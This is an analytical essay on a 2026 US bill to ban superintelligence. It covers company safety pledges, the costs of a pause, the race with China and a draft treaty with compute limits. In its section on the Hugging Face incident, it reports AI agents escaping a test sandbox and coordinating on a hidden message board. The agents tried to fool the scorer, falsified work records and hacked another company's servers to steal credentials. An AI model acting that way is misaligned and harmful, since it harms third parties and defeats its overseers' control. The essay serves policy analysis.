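The 2023 letter depended on competitors trusting one another. It called for a "verifiable" pause but did not explain how anyone would verify it, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. A lab that stopped would have fallen behind any lab that secretly continued. In May 2023, within the proposed six months, Google said it was training its Gemini model. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he registered a new AI company, xAI. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he also criticized the letter and did not present the delay as a response to it.

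The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not pause quickly, and the Sanders–Casar bill would do roughly that. Inspectors could check compliance against the bill's compute threshold, and its penalties would apply even to companies that never agreed to stop. However, the letter called for the pause to include "all key actors", and an American law would not bind developers in China.

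The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* had the more modest stated aim of creating "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. It succeeded, drawing more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. But the statement is a single sentence that assigns no one to enforce the prohibition or decide when to lift it.

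The two Senate bills provided for enforcers but lacked the votes to pass. A June 2026 copy of Legisletter's page on S. 2938 lists two cosponsors, one from each party, and no action since the Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee in September 2025. The summer's incidents revived it. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal had written to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, citing "rogue AI agent swarms". House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November election. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that by the end of September, Hawley was also promoting a separate bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents.

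S. 4214 had made no progress by May 2026, according to Congress.wiki. Its moratorium on data center construction would also be hard to lift. Congress would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, share AI's economic gains with workers, ensure that new data centers did not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, and give local communities the power to reject them. Even then, construction could not resume until a law expressly ended the moratorium. The Sanders–Casar bill would meet part of the first condition by requiring federal approval of advanced systems, but the published accounts mention nothing that would meet the others. If Congress passed both bills, the data center moratorium would probably outlast the Sanders–Casar pause.

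### What "permanent" means

The Sanders–Casar ban would be permanent, meaning it would have no expiry date or built-in procedure for lifting it. A later Congress could still repeal it, but would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and most legislation also needs 60 votes in the Senate. Scientific consensus and public support would be the agreed grounds for lifting the prohibition under the 2025 statement, but under the bill they would only be arguments for repeal, which Congress could ignore.

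The bill's pause could end once the government has hired staff and written rules, while lifting the statement's prohibition depends on what scientists have learned and what the public wants. The pause could therefore end without any advance in the science of controlling AI. Something similar happened with experiments that make dangerous viruses more transmissible or deadly. The US government paused new funding for some of this work in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017, once officials had a process for reviewing proposals, although the experiments themselves had not become safer.

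Sanders moved toward a permanent ban during 2026. His data center bill quotes the 2025 statement, with both its conditions, as an example of experts and company heads calling for "regulation and reasonable pauses". Six months later he proposed a prohibition without those conditions. His office said on 3 September that the new bill holds AI companies "to their words", citing promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop or delay work if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Those promises are also conditional, so they are a better argument for the pause than for a permanent ban.

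### Should the ban be permanent?

The best argument for a permanent ban is that lifting it too early could be a worse mistake than keeping it too long. A later Congress can repeal the ban, although people will have gone without the benefits of superintelligence in the meantime. If officials lift it too early and lose control of a superintelligence, there may be no way to correct the mistake. Companies that expect to earn enormous sums from superintelligence would also push constantly for any condition for lifting the ban to be declared met. They could fund favorable research, hire the scientists whose agreement counted, and lobby whoever decided whether a consensus existed.

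Some people also object to superintelligence even if it is safe. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the 2025 statement, called building it "unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". The historian Yuval Noah Harari also considers it unnecessary, and thinks controllable tools could deliver AI's benefits more reliably. Someone who objects to handing human decisions to machines would still object if the machines were proven reliable.

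Other signatories want the prohibition to end eventually. Bengio spoke of what scientists must learn "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post on the blog thezvi, also treats the prohibition as temporary.

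Genetic engineering is their best precedent. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, for fear of creating dangerous microbes. Scientists largely complied, met in California the following February, and agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards. By 1982, Americans with diabetes could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria. A permanent ban in 1974 would have prevented that unless Congress had repealed it. The comparison is limited because biologists could begin with weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories, while nobody knows how to contain a superintelligence securely enough to run the equivalent experiment.

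A permanent ban also weakens the incentive to do safety research. A conditional prohibition would give a company that wanted to build superintelligence a strong reason to pay for the research that could make building it legal. If the ban is permanent, that research could help the company only if Congress later lifted the ban, and the precursor rule might make some of the research a crime.

The bill also differs from earlier calls in its two definitions. A permanent ban on systems that could destroy or disempower humanity is fairly easy to defend, since no company legitimately needs that power. It is much harder to defend permanently banning systems that outperform people at most mental work, because the ban would cover useful software that nobody could use to seize control. Congress could make the first prohibition permanent and the second conditional, which would keep the bill's main protection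 and answer much of the criticism.

The conditional part could borrow a procedure from S. 2938, under which the energy secretary proposes changes to the definition of advanced AI systems and Congress must approve them. For superintelligence, experts would have to find that a system was safe and elected lawmakers would have to agree. These steps roughly match the statement's two conditions, although a vote in Congress is an imperfect measure of public support.

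Conditional prohibitions can also last a long time. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling and promised to reconsider by 1990. The halt took effect in the 1985–86 season and remains in force because members who oppose whaling have never lost the vote. Supporters of a long ban on superintelligence therefore may not need to make it permanent, as long as lifting it requires a decision.

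### Was Sanders the first politician to call for a ban?

Axios's claim that Sanders was the "first prominent American politician" to call for an outright ban is defensible only if "outright" means unconditional. Rice and Bannon, who are prominent in American politics but have never held elected office, called for a prohibition more than ten months earlier by signing the 2025 statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes the statement as seeking a ban until the technology can be deployed safely, so their call was conditional and does not contradict Axios.

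Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill does not contradict the claim either, because it asked officials for ways to prevent or manage superintelligence but did not propose to prohibit it. Casar is much less well known than Sanders but was just as early, since they announced the ban together. It is hard to prove that anyone was first, because one overlooked speech by a governor or member of Congress would disprove it. It is safer to say that Sanders and Casar turned a demand from scientists and activists into a federal bill and removed its conditions.

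### Signatories and endorsers

The 2025 statement, signed by Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry and others, supported a conditional prohibition and came out more than ten months before Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Signing it did not mean endorsing a permanent ban, a pause at 10^25 operations, a new federal department or 20-year prison sentences, but some coverage conflates the signatories with the people who endorsed the bill. Hinton later spoke at Sanders's Senate briefing, which did not amount to endorsing the bill either.

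The bill's supporters include current employees of AI companies. Cappelletti names two, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind. Scholz, who spoke only for himself, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is weaker than saying it should be permanent.

Hardin reports that in the opinion poll the Future of Life Institute published with its statement, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This result shows support for the statement's first condition, but not how many people would keep the ban after scientists agreed. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have subtracted the 5% who favored unregulated development from 100%, which would count people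 who were undecided, or who wanted fast development under regulation, as opponents of a race.

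## Why do Sanders and Casar want a ban, and how do critics answer?

Sanders and Casar want a ban because they believe AI companies are losing control of their products and will not stop on their own. Critics reply that a ban would give up large medical and economic gains to avoid dangers that may never appear. The incidents the sponsors cite are real, but they are better evidence for compulsory safety rules, and perhaps a pause, than for a permanent ban.

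The sponsors have not set out their case as a formal argument, but their press releases, interviews and calls with reporters in September 2026 contain one:

1. The people who build advanced AI admit that they do not fully understand it and are losing control of it.
2. Recent incidents confirm this.
3. The companies promised to stop if their technology outran their safeguards, and they have not kept their word.
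4. Losing control of a more powerful system could cause a catastrophe.
5. A few companies should not make such an important decision for everyone.

Therefore, Congress should pause advanced AI development now and ban superintelligence permanently.

The case for a ban also depends on the premise that milder measures would fail, which the sponsors seldom state. Many of their critics disagree with them mainly about that. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach".

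### What the companies have admitted

In his office's press release of 3 September, Sanders said that AI leaders "publicly acknowledge" both their limited understanding of AI and their loss of control over it. He is right that they acknowledge their limited understanding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers do not understand how their own systems work.

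The companies have been more guarded about losing control. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". Sam Altman said in an interview around the start of September that OpenAI had "needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security", according to Common Dreams. OpenAI has admitted that some of its agents escaped its control for days and that worse could follow, but it has not said that it is losing control of its technology in general.

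Some skeptics discount such warnings because calling a product dangerously powerful also promotes it. That objection is less convincing here because OpenAI also admitted missing early warnings and said that fixing the problems had delayed its research.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. In the test, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no route to the internet. Most of the agents involved in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

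Many of the tasks may have been impossible, since OpenAI later found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898. From 8 July, agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and looked for ways to cheat. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They counted about 1,200 agents on this unauthorized message board by 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

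Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But they wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had found them, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about the scorer. According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials for its internal systems. They also downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on the company's site. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen credentials, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement. The published accounts mention no injuries.

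Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion the next day and announced on 21 July that its own agents were responsible.

Altman called the breach of Hugging Face "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). By late August, OpenAI was describing the attack as a "warning shot" for the world.

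The sponsors' account of the incident is mostly accurate. They wrote that more than 1,000 agents had sent tens of thousands of messages, which fits the investigators' count. They also wrote that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. That is roughly right if the count starts on 8 July, but it leaves out earlier warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test.

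Sanders and Casar chose the most alarming messages to quote, including one about obeying the "collective". But few agents refused to take part in the attack, although others got in one another's way. At its height, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in.

### Loss of control or poor security?

The best evidence for loss of control is that the agents contacted one another, went online and attacked another company without being told to. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", yet the agents carried on. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then treated a "GO" message from a fellow agent as permission. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board only days before, and the agents built a new one.

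OpenAI's training probably made this behavior more likely. The company found that cheating and forbidden communication increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced some of the cheating. Better isolation would contain such a model but not change what it tries to do.

There is also plenty of evidence of poor security. OpenAI had turned off the protections it uses in public products so it could measure the models' full ability. It had also built a monitor that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure fell more than 100-fold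 in some cases. Rapid7, a security company, concludes that a test environment has to match the ability of the system inside it.

Poor security explains how the agents got out and why OpenAI took so long to notice, but not why so many of them tried. OpenAI's reassuring figures also warrant some caution, because it refined its monitoring with hindsight from this incident. Even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough, since a single agent set up the message board and such a reduction would still leave 12 of the 1,200 agents on it.

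The incident is weaker evidence that AI systems are plotting against people. Agents did try to falsify the records of their work, but in the cases that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. The attack is therefore a less clear example of "deceiving humans", one of the bill's precursor characteristics, than early press accounts suggested.

### Did the companies break their promises?

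Sanders and Casar quote promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay their work, and write that none of the three has taken "meaningful steps to back up these words". Each promise was narrower than it appears in their quotations.

In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) promised to "stop development" of a model if it would "uniquely enable" a step sufficient to cause a cyber, chemical or biological catastrophe, and if Meta could not reduce the risk. The framework did not cover loss of control. Its replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, does, and it sets a lower bar by covering models that would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. But in the corresponding passage, Meta no longer says it will stop development, only that it will take the measures in a table. The new policy opens with Meta's goal of bringing "personal superintelligence" to everyone, and the bill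 might make doing so a crime.

OpenAI promised in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to "halt further development" of a model with "Critical" abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI has since rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking. It released both models. OpenAI may still have kept its promise, because it had announced stronger safeguards in August, but the promise lets OpenAI decide for itself when the safeguards are good enough.

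Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, but it weakened that promise in February 2026. According to Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed it was leading the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This change is the best evidence for the sponsors' complaint, though their press release does not mention it.

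But the claim that no company had taken meaningful steps was already too strong on 3 September. By late August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It had also moved staff to safety work and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

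OpenAI's decision to shelve the model shows that a company will sometimes give up a product for safety reasons, so voluntary promises have some value. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. A competitor with lower standards could legally have released the same model. OpenAI also only withheld the model from release, while the sponsors were asking it to stop development.

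Outside scrutiny depends on the companies' cooperation too. In August Casar and dozens of other lawmakers asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security lapses, and he later complained that executives had not answered most of his questions. OpenAI did let Wijk and colleagues read more than a thousand transcripts, but the agreed scope excluded its planned repairs, and the company could redact non-public information. A law could give inspectors access without these limits.

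### Food trucks, Chernobyl and pandemics

Casar's comparison with food trucks exaggerates if he means that no law applies to AI companies. Hacking into another company's servers is a federal crime. But the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally punishes people who break in intentionally, and no one at OpenAI appears to have intended this attack. A health inspector can close a food truck whether or not the cook meant to poison anyone, but no federal official had similar authority over OpenAI's tests. The comparison is a good argument for inspectors who can stop dangerous work, but it is a poor argument for a ban, since cities inspect food trucks so that people can safely eat from them.

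Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The comparison fits the Hugging Face incident well, because the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test for which operators had disabled some of its protections. In 2005 a group of UN agencies and governments estimated that up to 4,000 people could eventually die from the radiation. Yet most countries with nuclear power kept it, improved reactor designs and agreed to warn one another about accidents. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until 2000. This history therefore supports strict regulation more than prohibition.

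Sanders also compared the danger to a global pandemic, which is closer to what he fears from superintelligence because software can copy itself and spread before anyone notices. The comparison also offers a precedent for a ban, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which prohibits countries from developing germ weapons but allows medical research on the same germs. A similar AI law would ban systems capable of destroying humanity and license most of the rest.

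In their September 3 press release, the sponsors added that people had recently used AI to create new viruses, and warned of bioweapons that could kill tens of millions. They did not identify the research. In the best-known case, from 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used DNA models to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. Those viruses do not infect people, but the experiment makes the fear more plausible. It does little to support the pause, which would not cover such small models. Rules aimed at biological models would address this danger more directly.

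### Who should decide?

Sanders objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) highlighted a similar line about chief executives who "write their own rules". This objection does not depend on any incident, and it would apply even if superintelligence turned out to be safe, because a few companies would still have made a choice that could change everyone's work and politics.

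The sponsors are right that such a decision should be public. Defenders of the companies could answer that customers also decide by choosing which products to use, but Hugging Face did not choose to take part in OpenAI's test, and people who never use AI would still suffer in a catastrophe.

That does not settle what the public should decide. Voters might prefer to let companies build superintelligence under strict supervision, or want the government to own part of the companies, as Sanders proposed in June. He also said that people "throughout the world" must determine the future, but Congress does not represent people in other countries.

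### What would a ban cost?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, objected on innovation grounds the day the bill was announced. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). He called many of the worst risks "speculative" and wanted safety research to continue alongside development. He also argued that a ban would help China.

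Castro called the bill "a sweeping ban on future advances". That is inaccurate, because the bill would permanently ban only superintelligence and would pause other advanced AI development. But no American company could train a larger successor to today's leading models during the pause, which would probably last two to five years, so his description is closer to the truth than the bill's title suggests.

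Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to "medical breakthroughs". His reply holds for specialized programs such as AlphaFold 2, which fall far below the threshold, but it is weaker for general-purpose models. Google's AI co-scientist, a system built on its Gemini 2.0 model, suggested existing drugs that might treat a form of leukemia, and some of them worked against cancer cells in the laboratory. Researchers could apparently keep using such a system during the pause, but they would have to wait for a more capable one. The wait might matter less than Castro implies, because AI can propose treatments much faster than doctors can test them. New drugs usually take a decade or more to reach patients, and most fail in human trials.

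Delay can still lead to deaths, and a rough calculation shows when a pause would be worth it. If a four-year pause delayed treatments that would save either 100,000 or 1 million lives a year worldwide, it would lead to 400,000 or 4 million deaths. Dividing that total by the number of people a catastrophe would kill gives how much the pause would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to prevent as many expected deaths as it causes.

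| Catastrophe | Deaths | Reduction needed if the pause costs 400,000 lives | Reduction needed if it costs 4 million lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Chernobyl | 4,000 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Another COVID-19, using the World Health Organization's estimate for 2020 and 2021 | 15 million | 2.7 percentage points | 27 percentage points |
| Human extinction | 8 billion | 0.005 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |

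The calculation counts only deaths among people now alive and ignores economic gains. It also assumes that an American pause would reduce the global risk at all. Even so, it shows that Sanders's examples support very different policies. Even a small chance of extinction could justify a pause that led to this many deaths, but fear of another Chernobyl could not. A permanent ban is harder to justify because the death toll would keep growing. If the ban led to a million deaths a year, then after 80 years it would need to have reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point to justify those deaths.

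Castro is right that nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, but the gains from future models are also predictions. Most of the existing benefits he points to come from models that the pause would apparently leave on the market. His hope that safety work can keep up with development is also hard to reconcile with Altman's remark that OpenAI had needed time to catch up.

A pause could also interfere with safety work. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack in part by training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. The pause would probably forbid OpenAI from retraining its largest models this way unless Congress exempted supervised safety work.

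### A ban, a pause or stricter rules?

Stricter rules would probably have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. If the law had required OpenAI to monitor its internal tests and stop them after a serious alarm, the staff on call could not have let the test continue in June. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Congress could require the same of every large developer and send inspectors to check, without stopping research.

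Supporters of a pause argue that AI abilities are improving faster than the methods for controlling them, so rules written for today's agents may not work for future ones. Sanders told Cappelletti that it doesn't take a genius to say "slow it down". OpenAI's decision to halt some training supports him. But the company tied its restart to evidence that its models and security had improved, while the bill would end the pause once the Department had staff and rules. The evidence favors a pause that ends when developers can show that their systems are under control.

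None of these incidents involved a superintelligence, so using them to justify a ban on it requires a larger inference. If developers cannot reliably control today's agents, they are unlikely to control far more capable ones with the same methods. That is a good reason to prohibit superintelligence for now, but it does not show that every future method will fail. The sponsors therefore need a separate argument for making the ban permanent, such as the risk that Congress would lift a temporary one too soon.

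## Could a ban in one country prevent superintelligence?

A ban that applied only in the United States would probably delay superintelligence rather than prevent it. American companies lead the field, so stopping them would push back the earliest date anyone could build it. But Chinese companies are close behind and could carry on. Preventing it permanently would require, at the very least, an agreement with China and inspectors able to check that both sides were keeping it. The bill would commit the government to seeking such an agreement, but the domestic ban and pause would take effect whether or not one was reached.

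### What the bill would do abroad

The bill would make it US policy to prevent the development of superintelligence through international agreements, coordination with allies, and measures such as export controls, according to the September 3 *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Roll Call reports that the bill text makes the Department and the State Department jointly responsible for pursuing the agreements.

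A duty to pursue an agreement is weak. The Constitution gives the president the power to conduct negotiations and requires the support of two-thirds of the senators voting for a treaty. A president who opposed an agreement could send a junior official to one meeting and say that the government had complied with the law.

The diplomatic goal is also narrower than the domestic rules. Both accounts describe agreements to stop superintelligence, but neither mentions asking other countries to pause work on ordinary advanced models. The negotiators could therefore succeed and still leave Chinese companies free to train models that American companies could not.

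Coordination with friendly governments matters most for computer chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The US has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan limited exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023. Such controls can slow a country that refuses to stop developing superintelligence, but a US president can loosen them. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

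Sanders's data center bill would go further by blocking exports of advanced chips to any country without laws to protect people from AI's dangers. This would give other governments a reason to pass such laws. The published descriptions of the superintelligence bill mention no such condition.

### The race objection

Critics of a domestic ban argue that if the United States stops developing superintelligence and China does not, the danger remains and China gains the advantage. Cappelletti calls this one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions on AI. Trump made a similar argument at the United Nations on 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, adding that the US led China "by a lot" and would keep its lead. He was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so he was not necessarily defending the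 systems the bill would ban.

The lead may be smaller than he suggested. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt, so they have no obvious motive to make a domestic pause look useless. If their estimate is right, Chinese companies could be ahead for most of a four-year pause.

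That is close to a worst case for the US. Chinese developers learn from American models and research, so their progress might slow if American progress did. American companies would also keep their chips and existing models, and Congress could end the pause if China pulled ahead. The loss would be permanent only if China gained a decisive advantage before the US could restart.

The other half of the objection, that the danger would remain, is true, but a domestic ban could still reduce it. Suppose that over some period American companies have a 20% chance of building a superintelligence and Chinese companies independently have a 10% chance. The chance that somebody builds one is 28%, and a fully effective American ban would cut it to 10%. If any superintelligence had a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction, the ban would reduce the risk of extinction by 1.8 percentage points, far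 more than the 0.05 points that would justify a pause that led to 4 million deaths. These numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence favors the ban. The more closely the two countries' chances of success are linked, the less a domestic ban achieves. Both countries use similar methods, so if American companies could have succeeded, Chinese companies probably could too, a little later.

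Trump and Sanders disagree most deeply about who would control a superintelligence. Trump assumes the country that builds the most powerful AI will control it. If so, letting China build it first could be a disaster for the US. Sanders thinks a superintelligence might act independently of everyone, in which case the country that built it would be no safer than its rival. His view weakens the case for racing, but it also makes a domestic ban inadequate on its own, because a superintelligence that escaped in Shenzhen would threaten Americans as much as one that escaped in San Francisco.

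### Should Congress wait for China?

Casar does not think a ban in one country could prevent superintelligence. His complaint that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments is a good reply to companies that want to regulate themselves, but not to someone who would accept binding rules as soon as China accepted them too.

A better reason not to wait is that an American law could have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, whatever China did, because the attack came from inside an American company's test. Waiting would also let any government block American safety rules by refusing to negotiate.

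Countries have acted first on arms control before, with mixed results. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention. But the convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own program. Nixon also gave up fairly little, because the US still had nuclear weapons. In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear testing and invited the US to join him. The Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

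The bill's ban on systems that could destroy humanity depends least on other countries doing the same, since no country gains from owning a machine it cannot control. But the pause would also stop commercially and militarily useful models, so how much the United States would lose by pausing depends heavily on whether China pauses too.

### How good is the comparison with nuclear weapons?

Sanders told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had understood that he had to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Gorbachev. "We can do that again now," Sanders said. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases and kept a permanent watch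 outside one missile factory in each country.

This precedent counters the claim that rivals who distrust each other cannot agree to give up powerful technology, but it gives less support to the bill's order of steps. Under Reagan, the US began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983, and the Soviet Union removed its own partly to get the American ones removed. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the US would stop first and then ask China to do the same, and China could gain time by negotiating slowly.

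AI would also be harder to inspect than missiles, which are large, have one purpose and come from a small number of factories. Inspectors could keep track of only some of the things an AI program depends on.

| | Can inspectors count it? | Can they tell what it is for? | How easy is it to hide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-range missile | Yes | Yes | Hard in large numbers |
| AI chips | Mostly, from factory and sales records | Only with access to the computers | Large clusters are hard to hide, small ones easy |
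| Trained model | No, because anyone with the file can copy it | Partly, by testing it | Easy, since it fits on a portable drive |
| Better training method | No | Partly, by questioning researchers | Very easy |

Chips are the best target for an agreement, much as enriched uranium is for nuclear inspectors. Developers need thousands of them for a large training run, few companies can make them, and the data centers that house them use a lot of electricity. But the same chip can train a dangerous model and answer customers' questions on the same day, so an inspector has to know what it is doing as well as where it is.

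An agreement could not simply copy the bill's definition of superintelligence either. Two American examiners would have trouble agreeing on whether a system outperformed people at most tasks, and an American and a Chinese examiner would have even more. They could more easily agree on how many operations a data center had performed.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues published a detailed plan for such an agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful countries, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. All countries would be encouraged to join. The institute estimates that an agreement between only the US and China would probably last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up.

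The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller ones. Its prohibition starts at a tenth of the bill's threshold. The table compares how the draft and the bill would treat new training runs of the same size as some earlier ones.

| Training run | Operations | Sanders–Casar pause | Draft treaty |
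|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10^21 | Allowed | Allowed |
| University model with 7 billion parameters | 8.4 × 10^22 | Allowed | Needs approval and monitoring |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10^24 | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Stopped | Prohibited |

The draft's limit is lower because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and because training methods keep improving. If China insisted on the draft's limits, Congress would have to tighten American law to match. If both countries adopted the bill's threshold, each could keep training models like DeepSeek-R1 and making them more capable.

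Enforcement would begin with finding the chips. Governments would require owners to report them, trace sales from the factories, look for unusual power use, and draw on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They could also demand inspections of suspicious sites. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

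A single cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of maximum speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so it could not easily break the prohibition. It could reach 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring is supposed to begin, in about 18 days. A government that secretly ran 100 such clusters could reach 10^24 in the same 18 days if it could link them without losing speed. Linking them would slow the work, but developers are getting better at training models across distant sites.

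Once the chips were in monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. The inspectors would initially need continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of the checking, so that inspectors could visit less often and owners could use their hardware more freely.

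The most controversial part of the plan is a ban on some research. If training methods kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, in a little more than four years a developer could use 10^22 operations to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 today, without needing approval. A single discovery can also reduce the required compute suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research that advances general AI toward superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, while allowing specialized work such as self-driving cars.

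They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the prohibited research. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list, because an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research. The bill's ban on automating AI research partly overlaps with these research restrictions, but the published descriptions of the bill do not mention a general ban on research into better training methods.

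Export controls would apply mainly to countries that refused to join. If anyone tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members could use diplomacy and sanctions, and then "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. That vague phrase could include cyberattacks or air strikes. Threatening China or the United States with these would be riskier than threatening a small country, because both have nuclear weapons.

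### Would the inspections work?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the plan. A member government might run a project in secret, or a country outside the agreement might run one openly. Inspections could expose trade and military secrets. Tracking researchers and chips would give governments powers they could use to oppress people, although the institute thinks letting a handful of people control a superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom.

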